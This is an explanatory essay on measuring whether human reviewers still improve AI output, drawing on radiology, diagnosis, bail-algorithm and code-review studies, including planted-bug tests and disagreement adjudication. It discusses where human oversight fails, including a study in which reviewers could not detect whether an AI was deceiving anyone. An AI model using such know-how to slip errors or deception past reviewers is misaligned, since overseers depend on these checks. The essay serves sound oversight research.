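An ideal radiologist would give a weight of 1 to both their own judgement and the AI's evidence, and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight (d = 0.88) but gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26), which is called automation neglect.

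The advice sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Neglect alone can't explain the harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up better off.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a scan and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI is the better reader and the radiologist has no information beyond the scan, the radiologist should lower their estimate. But a radiologist who forgets that both estimates come from the same scan will compare the AI's 30% with the usual 10% and take it as further evidence that the patient has the condition.

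Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9. With b at 0.26, the radiologist multiplies their own odds by 3.9^0.26, or about 1.4, and moves from 50% to 59%, even though the AI's figure was lower than their original 50%.

The experiment shows the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average if they could see it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how overlooking the overlap would affect each reading:

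| Effect of overlooking the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change means the AI's advice helped. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by how often they occur.

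The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should judge it: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The answer depends on how the cost of missing a condition compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, which is about $10. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

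So most cases were best left to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. The AI alone beat assisted radiologists where it was confident that the condition was absent, and radiologists did better than the AI where it was unsure. An organisation can therefore pass the second crossover on one group of cases while its reviewers are still useful on another. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's prediction would have been best in many more cases, so training might change the result.

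### When the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't

Reviewers often object that such tests leave out information about a case that they have and the AI doesn't. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not, but an AI that sees only the image can't take the cough into account.

The experiment's results on clinical history partly support this objection. Access to the history brought radiologists' answers 4% closer to the panel's, while access to the AI's predictions made no significant difference. But the benefit was small, and the AI, which never saw the history, was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though the panel had used the history to set the correct answers.

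Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal reader would do by combining the AI's prediction with the judgement of a radiologist who had seen the patient's history. This reader would reach an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' judgement therefore added some information, but even perfect review could improve on the AI only slightly.

An organisation can check whether its own reviewers have this kind of knowledge by grouping cases by the AI's prediction. It can then see whether, within each group, reviewers working without the AI give higher probabilities to the patients who turn out to have the condition. The radiologists did so at every level of the AI's prediction, so they had noticed something the prediction didn't reflect. If reviewers can't do this, no method of combining their judgement with the AI's prediction will beat the AI alone.

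A small amount of separate information can occasionally matter a lot. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are confident enough in the diagnosis. Suppose it affects one patient in 1,000 and doctors treat when the probability exceeds 50%. The AI finds a clue that multiplies the odds by 100, and the doctor finds an unrelated clue that does the same. Either clue alone raises the probability to about 9%, so the doctor wouldn't treat the patient, but both together raise it to 91%.

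If an organisation tested the doctor and the AI only separately on such cases, each would miss every patient and seem useless. The organisation would have to test them together to see that they can find the disease as a pair.

The reviewers' advantage may also be temporary. CheXpert lacked the clinical history because privacy rules make such records hard to collect for training, and many newer models can read notes as well as images. A fair test should therefore give the AI all the information the organisation could supply in practice. The organisation should repeat the test when it can supply more, because reviewers who improve the results today may no longer do so once the AI can read the same notes.

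### How often the pair beats its better member

The chest X-ray result is fairly typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

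People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The fracture study fits this pattern, because the radiologists were more accurate than the tool and did better still when they used it.

If the pattern holds for a particular task, the second crossover will come soon after the first. An organisation that finds that its AI outperforms its reviewers should suspect that the reviewers' changes are already making the output worse, and test this promptly.

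But the average is a poor guide to any single workplace. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely, and 97.7% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in decision-making tasks, and significantly better results in tasks where people created something, such as text. Most reviewing is decision-making, so it belongs to the group where losses were more common.

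An early trial with a language model produced a similar result in general medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

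The physicians had no training in how to question the model, while the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt rather than from physicians rejecting good advice. To isolate the effect of the review, a test has to score the AI alone on the same answers that the reviewers see.

Later results were better for assisted physicians. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on managing patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no measurable benefit from adding a physician to the AI.

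According to the medical reference service epocrates, a newer model has since scored a median of 89% on management cases, compared with 41% for physicians assisted by GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. Because the assisted physicians used an older model, the 48-point gap doesn't measure the effect of their review. But the results do show how quickly a finding about assisted physicians can go out of date.

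### Why combining answers gained so little

A person and an AI could also answer separately, with a fixed rule for choosing which answer to use. This avoids the errors people make when weighing an AI's advice, but the rule has to select the right answer when the two disagree. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested several such rules on questions about science, factual claims, long documents and whether someone was being deceptive. The answers came from more than 420 people recruited online and from GPT-5-mini, a small, inexpensive model.

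| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One person | 43.5% |
| Majority of three people | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| AI and people combined by a rule | 69.3% |

The combination gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. One reason is that the AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions. Even a rule that always chose the correct answer when either the AI or the people had it would have scored about 78%.

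The other reason is that the rules captured very little of this possible gain. They relied on how confident the AI and the people were, for example by using a person's answer when the AI's confidence was low. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, but GPT-5-mini was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the 122 low-confidence questions described earlier. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was better than the AI alone by the equivalent of less than one question.

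Another form of help split each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts where the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it produced no correct answers on the questions about deception, which matter most to people who oversee AI. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

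These figures come from online volunteers and one small model. Experts would probably have corrected more of the AI's mistakes, while a stronger AI would have left fewer to correct. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger, but an organisation can measure how often its reviewers are right and the AI is wrong. Choosing between the reviewers' answers and the AI's can raise the AI's score by at most that share of cases.

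### Fair human baselines

Every claim that an AI has overtaken people depends on which people took the test and what resources they were allowed to use. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much this can matter. It works through a case step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order, and several AI agents discuss the diagnosis as a panel of doctors might.

Microsoft first reported results for its diagnostic AI in 2025, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI diagnosed about 85% correctly, compared with 20% for 21 American and British physicians. The physicians were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that modern medical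 practice depends on such resources, and that 21 physicians were too few to support broad conclusions.

The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 dealt with part of this objection. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives separate results for physicians with and without reference materials:

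| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% |
| Physicians with textbooks and web search | 36% |
| Physicians without reference materials | 22% |

The critics were right that the ban on references had lowered the physicians' scores, but allowing references closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap between the physicians and the system. On less extreme cases from US emergency department records, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

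The comparison was still between a simulated panel and generalist physicians working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult, and the comparison did not include them.

Whether that is fair depends on what the test is for. If a general physician working alone will review the system's diagnoses, such a physician is the right baseline, and the system is well past the first crossover on these cases. If a hospital would otherwise send the patient to a team of specialists, it needs to know how well that team would do. None of these results shows whether physicians improve MAI-DxO's diagnoses or make them worse. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could test this if it records the system's diagnosis before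 the physicians change it.

Scores on the same kind of test can vary widely depending on who takes it. When researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with PhD-level training in the subject scored 65%. According to Margondai and colleagues, the figure rises to 74% if mistakes the experts later recognised don't count. On a selection of these questions, the online volunteers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* averaged 38%, and GPT-5-mini scored 68%. The AI was far ahead of the volunteers, but whether it had caught up with the experts depends on whether those mistakes count.

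Researchers also have to decide whether to compare an AI with a typical person or with the combined best results of a group. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, but almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person. An AI that solved 80% would do better than the average attempt but worse than the group as a whole.

Some published human baselines are assumed rather than measured. In a chart of human and AI performance, Margondai and colleagues set the human score at 100% for a test of office work and another of household chores, because people routinely do such tasks. But people make mistakes and leave tasks unfinished, so an AI could overtake them long before it reached 100%.

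People may also try less hard in a test than at work, especially if the pay is poor. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. They also compared the participants with the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and found no noticeable difference in accuracy. An organisation with good records can make the same comparison before it trusts its own test.

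Time limits need similar care, because the research engineering comparison showed that they can change whether humans or the AI perform better. The radiologists had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. Reviewers who normally have one minute per case should have one minute in the test, because the organisation needs to know how well they review under their actual working conditions.

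Reviewers' normal working conditions increasingly include AI. A physician with web search, for example, may read an AI-written summary before any medical source. If reviewers use a chatbot to check another AI's work, a score meant to measure the reviewer alone will partly reflect the chatbot's ability. An organisation may therefore need to test reviewers with and without the chatbot to learn whether the person or the chatbot is catching the errors.

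## Checking who was right when reviewer and AI disagree

A side-by-side test takes reviewers away from their normal work and covers only the cases that somebody chose for it. An organisation that already uses an AI can learn much of the same from its daily cases, in three steps:

- Record the reviewer's answer before showing them the AI's.
- Collect the cases where the two answers differ.
- Ask someone else to decide which answer was right, without telling them whose it was.

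Deciding afterwards which side was right is called *adjudication*.

The reviewer has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, because people change their answers once they have seen it. Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common, perhaps because it shielded the judges from blame. If reviewers see the AI's answer first, the log will contain too few disagreements. Recording a separate answer takes extra time, so an organisation could require it only in a random sample of cases.

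Adjudicators shouldn't know which answer came from the AI, because the label can affect their judgement, as it did for the Greek teachers who corrected marks. Removing the label may not be enough if the AI writes in a recognisable style, so it is safer to show only the two conclusions, in random order.

### Why the disagreements are enough

Every case that the AI gets right is either one that both sides get right or one that only the AI gets right. The same goes for the reviewer, so

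AI's accuracy = both right + only AI right

reviewer's accuracy = both right + only reviewer right

Subtracting one from the other gives

AI's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy = only AI right − only reviewer right

To find out whether the reviewer or the AI is more accurate, a checker needs to look only at the cases where they disagree. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The AI reaches the first crossover, where its accuracy equals the reviewer's, when it is right in half of the disagreements that one of them gets right. This holds whether or not their mistakes are independent.

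Adjudicating disagreements also helps show whether the AI or the reviewer is more accurate, which the agreement rate alone can't do. If their accuracies were swapped, the agreement rate would stay the same, but the share of disagreements in which the AI is right would go from below half to above half, or the reverse.

On a yes-or-no question, either the reviewer or the AI must be right when they disagree. On other questions, both can be wrong in different ways, and those cases count for neither side. Checking disagreements also measures only the difference in accuracy between the two. The gap is 10 points whether the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 85%, or the AI 60% and the reviewer 50%. An organisation that wants to know how often both are wrong therefore still has to check some of the cases where they agree.

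*Beyond AI advice* reports that people and AI systems disagreed in about a third of cases across ten datasets from real tasks. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%. The AI was therefore right in 62% of the disagreements and was about 8 percentage points more accurate overall. Its accuracy was 77%, so the people's was about 69%.

### How many disagreements it takes

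Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI alone is right in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the reviewer alone is right in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the AI is right in about 77% of those.

Showing that the AI is ahead is then like showing that a coin lands heads 77% of the time instead of 50%. If p is the AI's share of the wins, the number of disagreements needed is about

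n = (0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

This gives an 80% chance of a result statistically significant at the 5% level. The table applies it to the same reviewer and four possible AIs, assuming the adjudicator is always right.

| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements the AI wins | Disagreements needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 54% | about 1,100 | about 4,700 |
| 90% | 61% | about 150 | about 680 |
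| 93% | 70% | about 47 | about 240 |
| 95% | 77% | about 25 | about 130 |

For a two-point lead, checking only disagreements reduces the number of cases someone has to mark from 4,700 to 1,100. But the cases don't arrive any faster, so part of the lag is statistical and would remain even with attentive reviewers and perfect adjudicators.

The comparison takes fewer cases when the AI and the reviewer make more of their mistakes on the same cases. In the top row of the table, they are both wrong on the same 2% or so of cases. If that overlap were 10%, with each one's accuracy unchanged, they would disagree in only 8% of cases, and the AI would be right in five of every eight disagreements. About 125 disagreements, from some 1,500 cases, would then be enough.

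### Auditing overrides

Checking whether overrides were right can reveal the second crossover, when they start to spoil more answers than they fix. To detect both crossovers, an organisation should record the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer in each case. Disagreements between the first two answers show whether the reviewer or the AI is more accurate, and the overrides show whether review still helps.

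In year three of the invented example, the reviewer fixes about 5 answers in every 100 cases and spoils about 8, so only 39% of these overrides are right. Overseers would need about 150 such overrides, from some 1,100 cases, to show that review was making the output worse. They would need only about 240 cases to show that the AI was more accurate than the reviewer, because that gap is 8 points, while review lowers accuracy by 3. Overseers can therefore have evidence that the AI is better long before they have enough evidence to end review.

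The number of overrides is a poor measure of accuracy unless someone checks who was right, because reviewers also override more or less often for other reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges were up for re-election, then returned to their usual practice soon after. The rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again barely changed.

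### When a decision hides its own outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. When a US bail judge releases a defendant the algorithm would have detained, the court can see whether that person returns for trial and avoids arrest in the meantime. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, no one can observe what that person would have done if freed. Adjudicators can therefore settle only the first kind of disagreement. Screening has the same gap when only the AI flags a patient and no one orders a biopsy.

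Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with this. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

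Angelova and colleagues found that the simplest approach, assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant, puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

They got a useful answer by comparing judges with each other. Within a given shift, it was close to random which judge a defendant met, so the judges saw similar defendants. But some released about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers proceeded as follows:

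1. They took all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off. For each judge, they calculated the share released and the rate of misconduct among those released.
2. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free, including those whom judges detained.
3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
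4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge didn't look less accurate just for being more lenient.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm alone would have. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, an increase of 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

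The result depends on how far the line in step 2 can be trusted. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed whatever most favoured the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of the judges still did worse. The conclusion also held for different types of misconduct. Since the judges had seen the algorithm's advice, the study suggests that most of them were past the second crossover.

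A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared bail decisions made with and without a risk assessment tool's recommendations. The recommendations didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than human judgement, in particular by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

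The trial used a different solution to the problem of hidden outcomes. Suppose a mistake means either freeing someone who then offends or demanding bail from someone who would not have offended. Then

mistakes = 2 × (freed and offended) + (given bail) − (would offend if freed)

The factor of 2 arises because each person who should have been given bail but went free is also missing from the correct bail decisions. Nobody knows the last term, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the tool's advice, so it cancels when researchers subtract one total from the other. The cases that both sides get right cancel in the disagreement formula in the same way. Researchers can therefore measure the difference between two ways of deciding without knowing how many mistakes either one makes. The tool never decided cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only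 a range for comparisons with its decisions.

The two bail studies used different algorithms in different places and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tested how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the tool's actual recommendations, which tended to be harsher than the human decisions when the two differed. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. An organisation that finds this in its own audit may be able to fix it by moving the algorithm's threshold instead of relying on reviewers to correct individual cases.

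### What the better judges imply for averages

The average increase of 2.4 points in misconduct may not justify ending every judge's power to override, because it combines judges who did harm with judges who helped. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups by their likely performance. Compared with the algorithm, the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

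For these figures to average 2.4, the stronger group must have handled about 22% of the cases. If those judges alone had been able to override the algorithm, misconduct would have been about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers sorted the judges into groups using the same results. But it shows that the second crossover can come at different times for different reviewers, even on the same task.

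The stronger judges were hard to recognise, because they had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. The only clear difference in background was that they were less likely to be former police officers. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

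The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no clear change.

A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so these differences were not just luck. But with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. An organisation may therefore learn that some reviewers still improve the AI's work long before it can tell which ones do.

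### Letting a second person break the tie

Adjudication can also happen before a decision takes effect. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers simulated this procedure with existing data, running every possible pair of people through it. The data contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Because the procedure was only simulated, the second person never knew that a case was in dispute. In real use, knowing this might make the second person more careful.

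Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice. The difference ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 overall. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
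| Second person, without the AI's advice | 71% | 47% |

People who had already given an answer tended to keep it, whether it was right or wrong. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but those were less common than its correct answers. In every 100 cases, the rounded figures imply about 8 more right answers where the AI was correct (left column) and 4 fewer where it was wrong (right column).

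The gain required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases and depended on how accurate that person was. Results were 1 to 3 points worse than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, and 6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. Because most cases don't reach the tiebreaker, an organisation could reserve this role for its most accurate people.

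Tie-breaking fails when people can barely do the task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who saw the AI's answer together with its stated accuracy did 6 points better than the tie-breaking procedure. In 16 comparisons with advice that included explanations or similar information, tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three, and all three involved these hotel reviews.

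Tie-breaking also does little to improve on a strong AI. With the figures in the table, the second person resolves about 21 disagreements correctly per 100 cases (71% of 21 plus 47% of 13). Accepting the AI's answer every time would also get 21 right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure on six datasets. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. Tie-breaking therefore suits organisations that must have a person approve every decision, but it doesn't reverse the second crossover.

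### Adjudicators who share the reviewer's blind spots

Tiebreakers do much worse than they would if everyone made mistakes independently, because people tend to make the same mistakes. If mistakes were independent, two people who are each right 85% of the time would improve on an AI until it reached about 97% accuracy. But Berger and colleagues found that in five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, even after allowing for the agreement expected by chance.

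When an organisation uses adjudicators to find out whether the reviewer or the AI is better, the worse side can come out ahead if the adjudicators share its mistakes, as can happen with an expert panel. Suppose again that the AI is right 93% of the time and the reviewer 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. The AI should then win 70% of the disagreements.

Suppose instead that the adjudicator had the same training as the reviewer, and repeats half of the reviewer's mistakes and agrees with 95% of the reviewer's correct judgements. The AI then appears to win only 37% of the disagreements. The organisation would conclude that its reviewers were well ahead, and collecting more cases would make it more certain of this.

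An adjudicator who makes as many mistakes as the reviewer, but independently, distorts the result much less. If the adjudicator is right 85% of the time on every kind of case, the AI would be judged right in 64% of the disagreements. That is still more than half, so the organisation would reach the right conclusion, but it would need more cases.

Adjudicators can also make the same mistakes as the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, the second person was right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right, although people averaged about 69% overall. The cases that misled the AI seem to have misled many people too. If the second person had adjudicated the disagreements, they would have wrongly rejected the AI's answer in about 6 of every 100 cases and wrongly accepted it in about 7. The AI would have appeared to be right in 64% of the disagreements, close to the true 62%, but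 only because the two kinds of error happened to roughly cancel out.

One remedy is to give adjudicators information that the reviewer lacked, such as a later scan or the result of a further test. Another is to measure their errors on old disagreements where the truth has since come out. Let s be how often they side with the AI when it is right, and t how often they side with it when it is wrong. Then

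AI's true share of wins = (apparent share − t) / (s − t)

For the adjudicator with the reviewer's blind spots, s is 50% and t is 5%, and the formula corrects the apparent 37% to about 70%. The correction works only if the old disagreements resemble the new ones, and it becomes less reliable as s and t get closer together. If they are equal, the adjudicator has passed the third crossover too, and adjudicating more cases won't show whether the reviewer or the AI is ahead.

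## Planting errors and counting missed ones: code review

Checking disagreements can't reveal a fault that both the reviewer and the AI missed, and such faults may be common in code review. A programmer who wants to change a program submits the change for review in a pull request. A reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on anything that looks wrong and decides whether the programmer may merge the change into the shared code. Approval means only that the reviewer found no reason to block the change, which may still contain any number of faults.

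Measuring a code reviewer's precision is fairly easy, because someone can check each fault the reviewer reports. Measuring recall requires the total number of faults, which nobody knows. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of the fixes, it estimates that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present at the start within ten years. If so, the first 18 months of fixes revealed at most about a third of them.

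One remedy is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Another is to have two reviewers search separately, then estimate the total number of faults from how much their findings overlap.

### OpenAI's test with planted bugs

A *planted error* is a fault that someone deliberately puts into work to measure how often a reviewer finds it. OpenAI used planted errors on a large scale in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code that ChatGPT had written. Both models are long out of date, but the test's design is still useful.

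Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had caught it in review, which gave the researchers an answer key. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code. OpenAI asked them to keep only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

Other contractors then looked for the bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. They came from the pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, so the test measured the reviewers OpenAI relied on.

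CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, though McAleese and colleagues plot the catch rates without giving exact figures. If recall is the measure, the first crossover had already happened for these reviewers. The ChatGPT result is especially convincing because the contractors had favoured bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on bugs planted in the same way.

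The contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they didn't know a particular software library. The researchers thought some people could surely have beaten the models.

The models also reported far more faults that didn't exist, along with more trivial complaints. A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include both the real one and false ones. CriticGPT invented fewer faults than ChatGPT but still many more than people did.

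In another part of the study, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. These teams found about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. Whether the contractors had passed the second crossover therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a bug than to chase a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. The paper also scores CriticGPT alone, on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Other contractors preferred the critique from a person working with CriticGPT to an unassisted person's in 60.4% of cases, and preferred CriticGPT's own critique to the unassisted person's in 62.8%. The difference could be due to chance, so there was no sign on this measure that people's edits helped.

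### How planted faults differ from real ones

A catch rate for planted bugs applies to real bugs only if the two are equally hard to find. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested this with code that describes computer hardware. Twelve AI models reviewed versions of the same 42 designs, some containing a mistake that an AI had really made and others a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a test using only planted bugs would have understated their miss rate by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out because it alters one visible symbol, while a real AI mistake sits inside code that the AI generated to look right.

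*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reported a much wider gap. The best of five models had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on changes from real projects. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones, and a program had derived the answer key for the real bugs from programmers' later fixes. The longer changes and the poor answer key probably explain much of the drop.

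At OpenAI, by contrast, contractors found the planted bugs harder than the natural ones. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs in that comparison, so the hardest natural bugs were missing. Whether planted bugs are too easy or too hard depends on how well the planter hid them and where the real ones came from.

Other researchers have checked whether people can recognise a planted fault as artificial. Reviewers who can will know that someone is testing them. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), reviewers could not reliably tell 12 planted performance faults from 12 natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could separate its planted bugs from those in another collection. These results don't show that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, because the judges already knew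 that each example contained a fault.

Accidental clues in the code can also reveal a planted bug. Zietsman (2026) planted one in a function that works out which day a gas delivery belongs to. Amazon's AI reviewer found it in all five attempts. Zietsman then noticed that the code loaded a tool it never used, which hinted at the missing step. With that line removed, the same reviewer found the bug in two of five attempts.

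A fair test also needs work without planted faults, because a person who sends every change back would catch every planted fault. Across Mahmud's full set of 114 designs, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the faulty designs, but it also flagged 59% of the correct ones. Reviewers who flag faulty and clean work equally often have passed the third crossover, however high their catch rate is.

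Reviewers should also have to say what the fault is. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

The test needs many different bugs. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared ways of running AI reviewers on eight planted bugs, with three attempts at each. One comparison seemed statistically significant (p = 0.017). But a reviewer who misses a bug once will often miss it again, so three attempts at one bug provide less evidence than one attempt at each of three bugs. After Kwon allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.0625 and the result was no longer significant.

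If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 different planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%. If they find 120 of 200, it runs from 53% to 67%. An organisation can spread the faults over months of ordinary work, as long as it keeps a list and removes each one before the code goes into use.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a later catch carry the mark. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many faults there are. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it needs only the total number of faults that each of two inspectors found alone and the total that both found, across all the items.

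Suppose an AI finds 40 real faults in a set of changes. People who review the same changes separately find 15, and 12 of those are also on the AI's list. The AI has therefore found 12 of the people's 15 faults, or 80%. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the faults, the AI has found about 80% of the total, so

total = AI's faults × people's faults / faults in common = 40 × 15 / 12 = 50

On this estimate, the AI catches 80% of the faults and the people catch 30%. Together they have found 43 different faults, which leaves about 7 that neither has found.

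The AI found 40 faults and the people found 15, so the AI has the higher recall however many faults the code contains. Estimating the total also shows how many faults both missed. The estimate requires someone to confirm that each finding is real, preferably without knowing who reported it, because invented faults would inflate the estimate.

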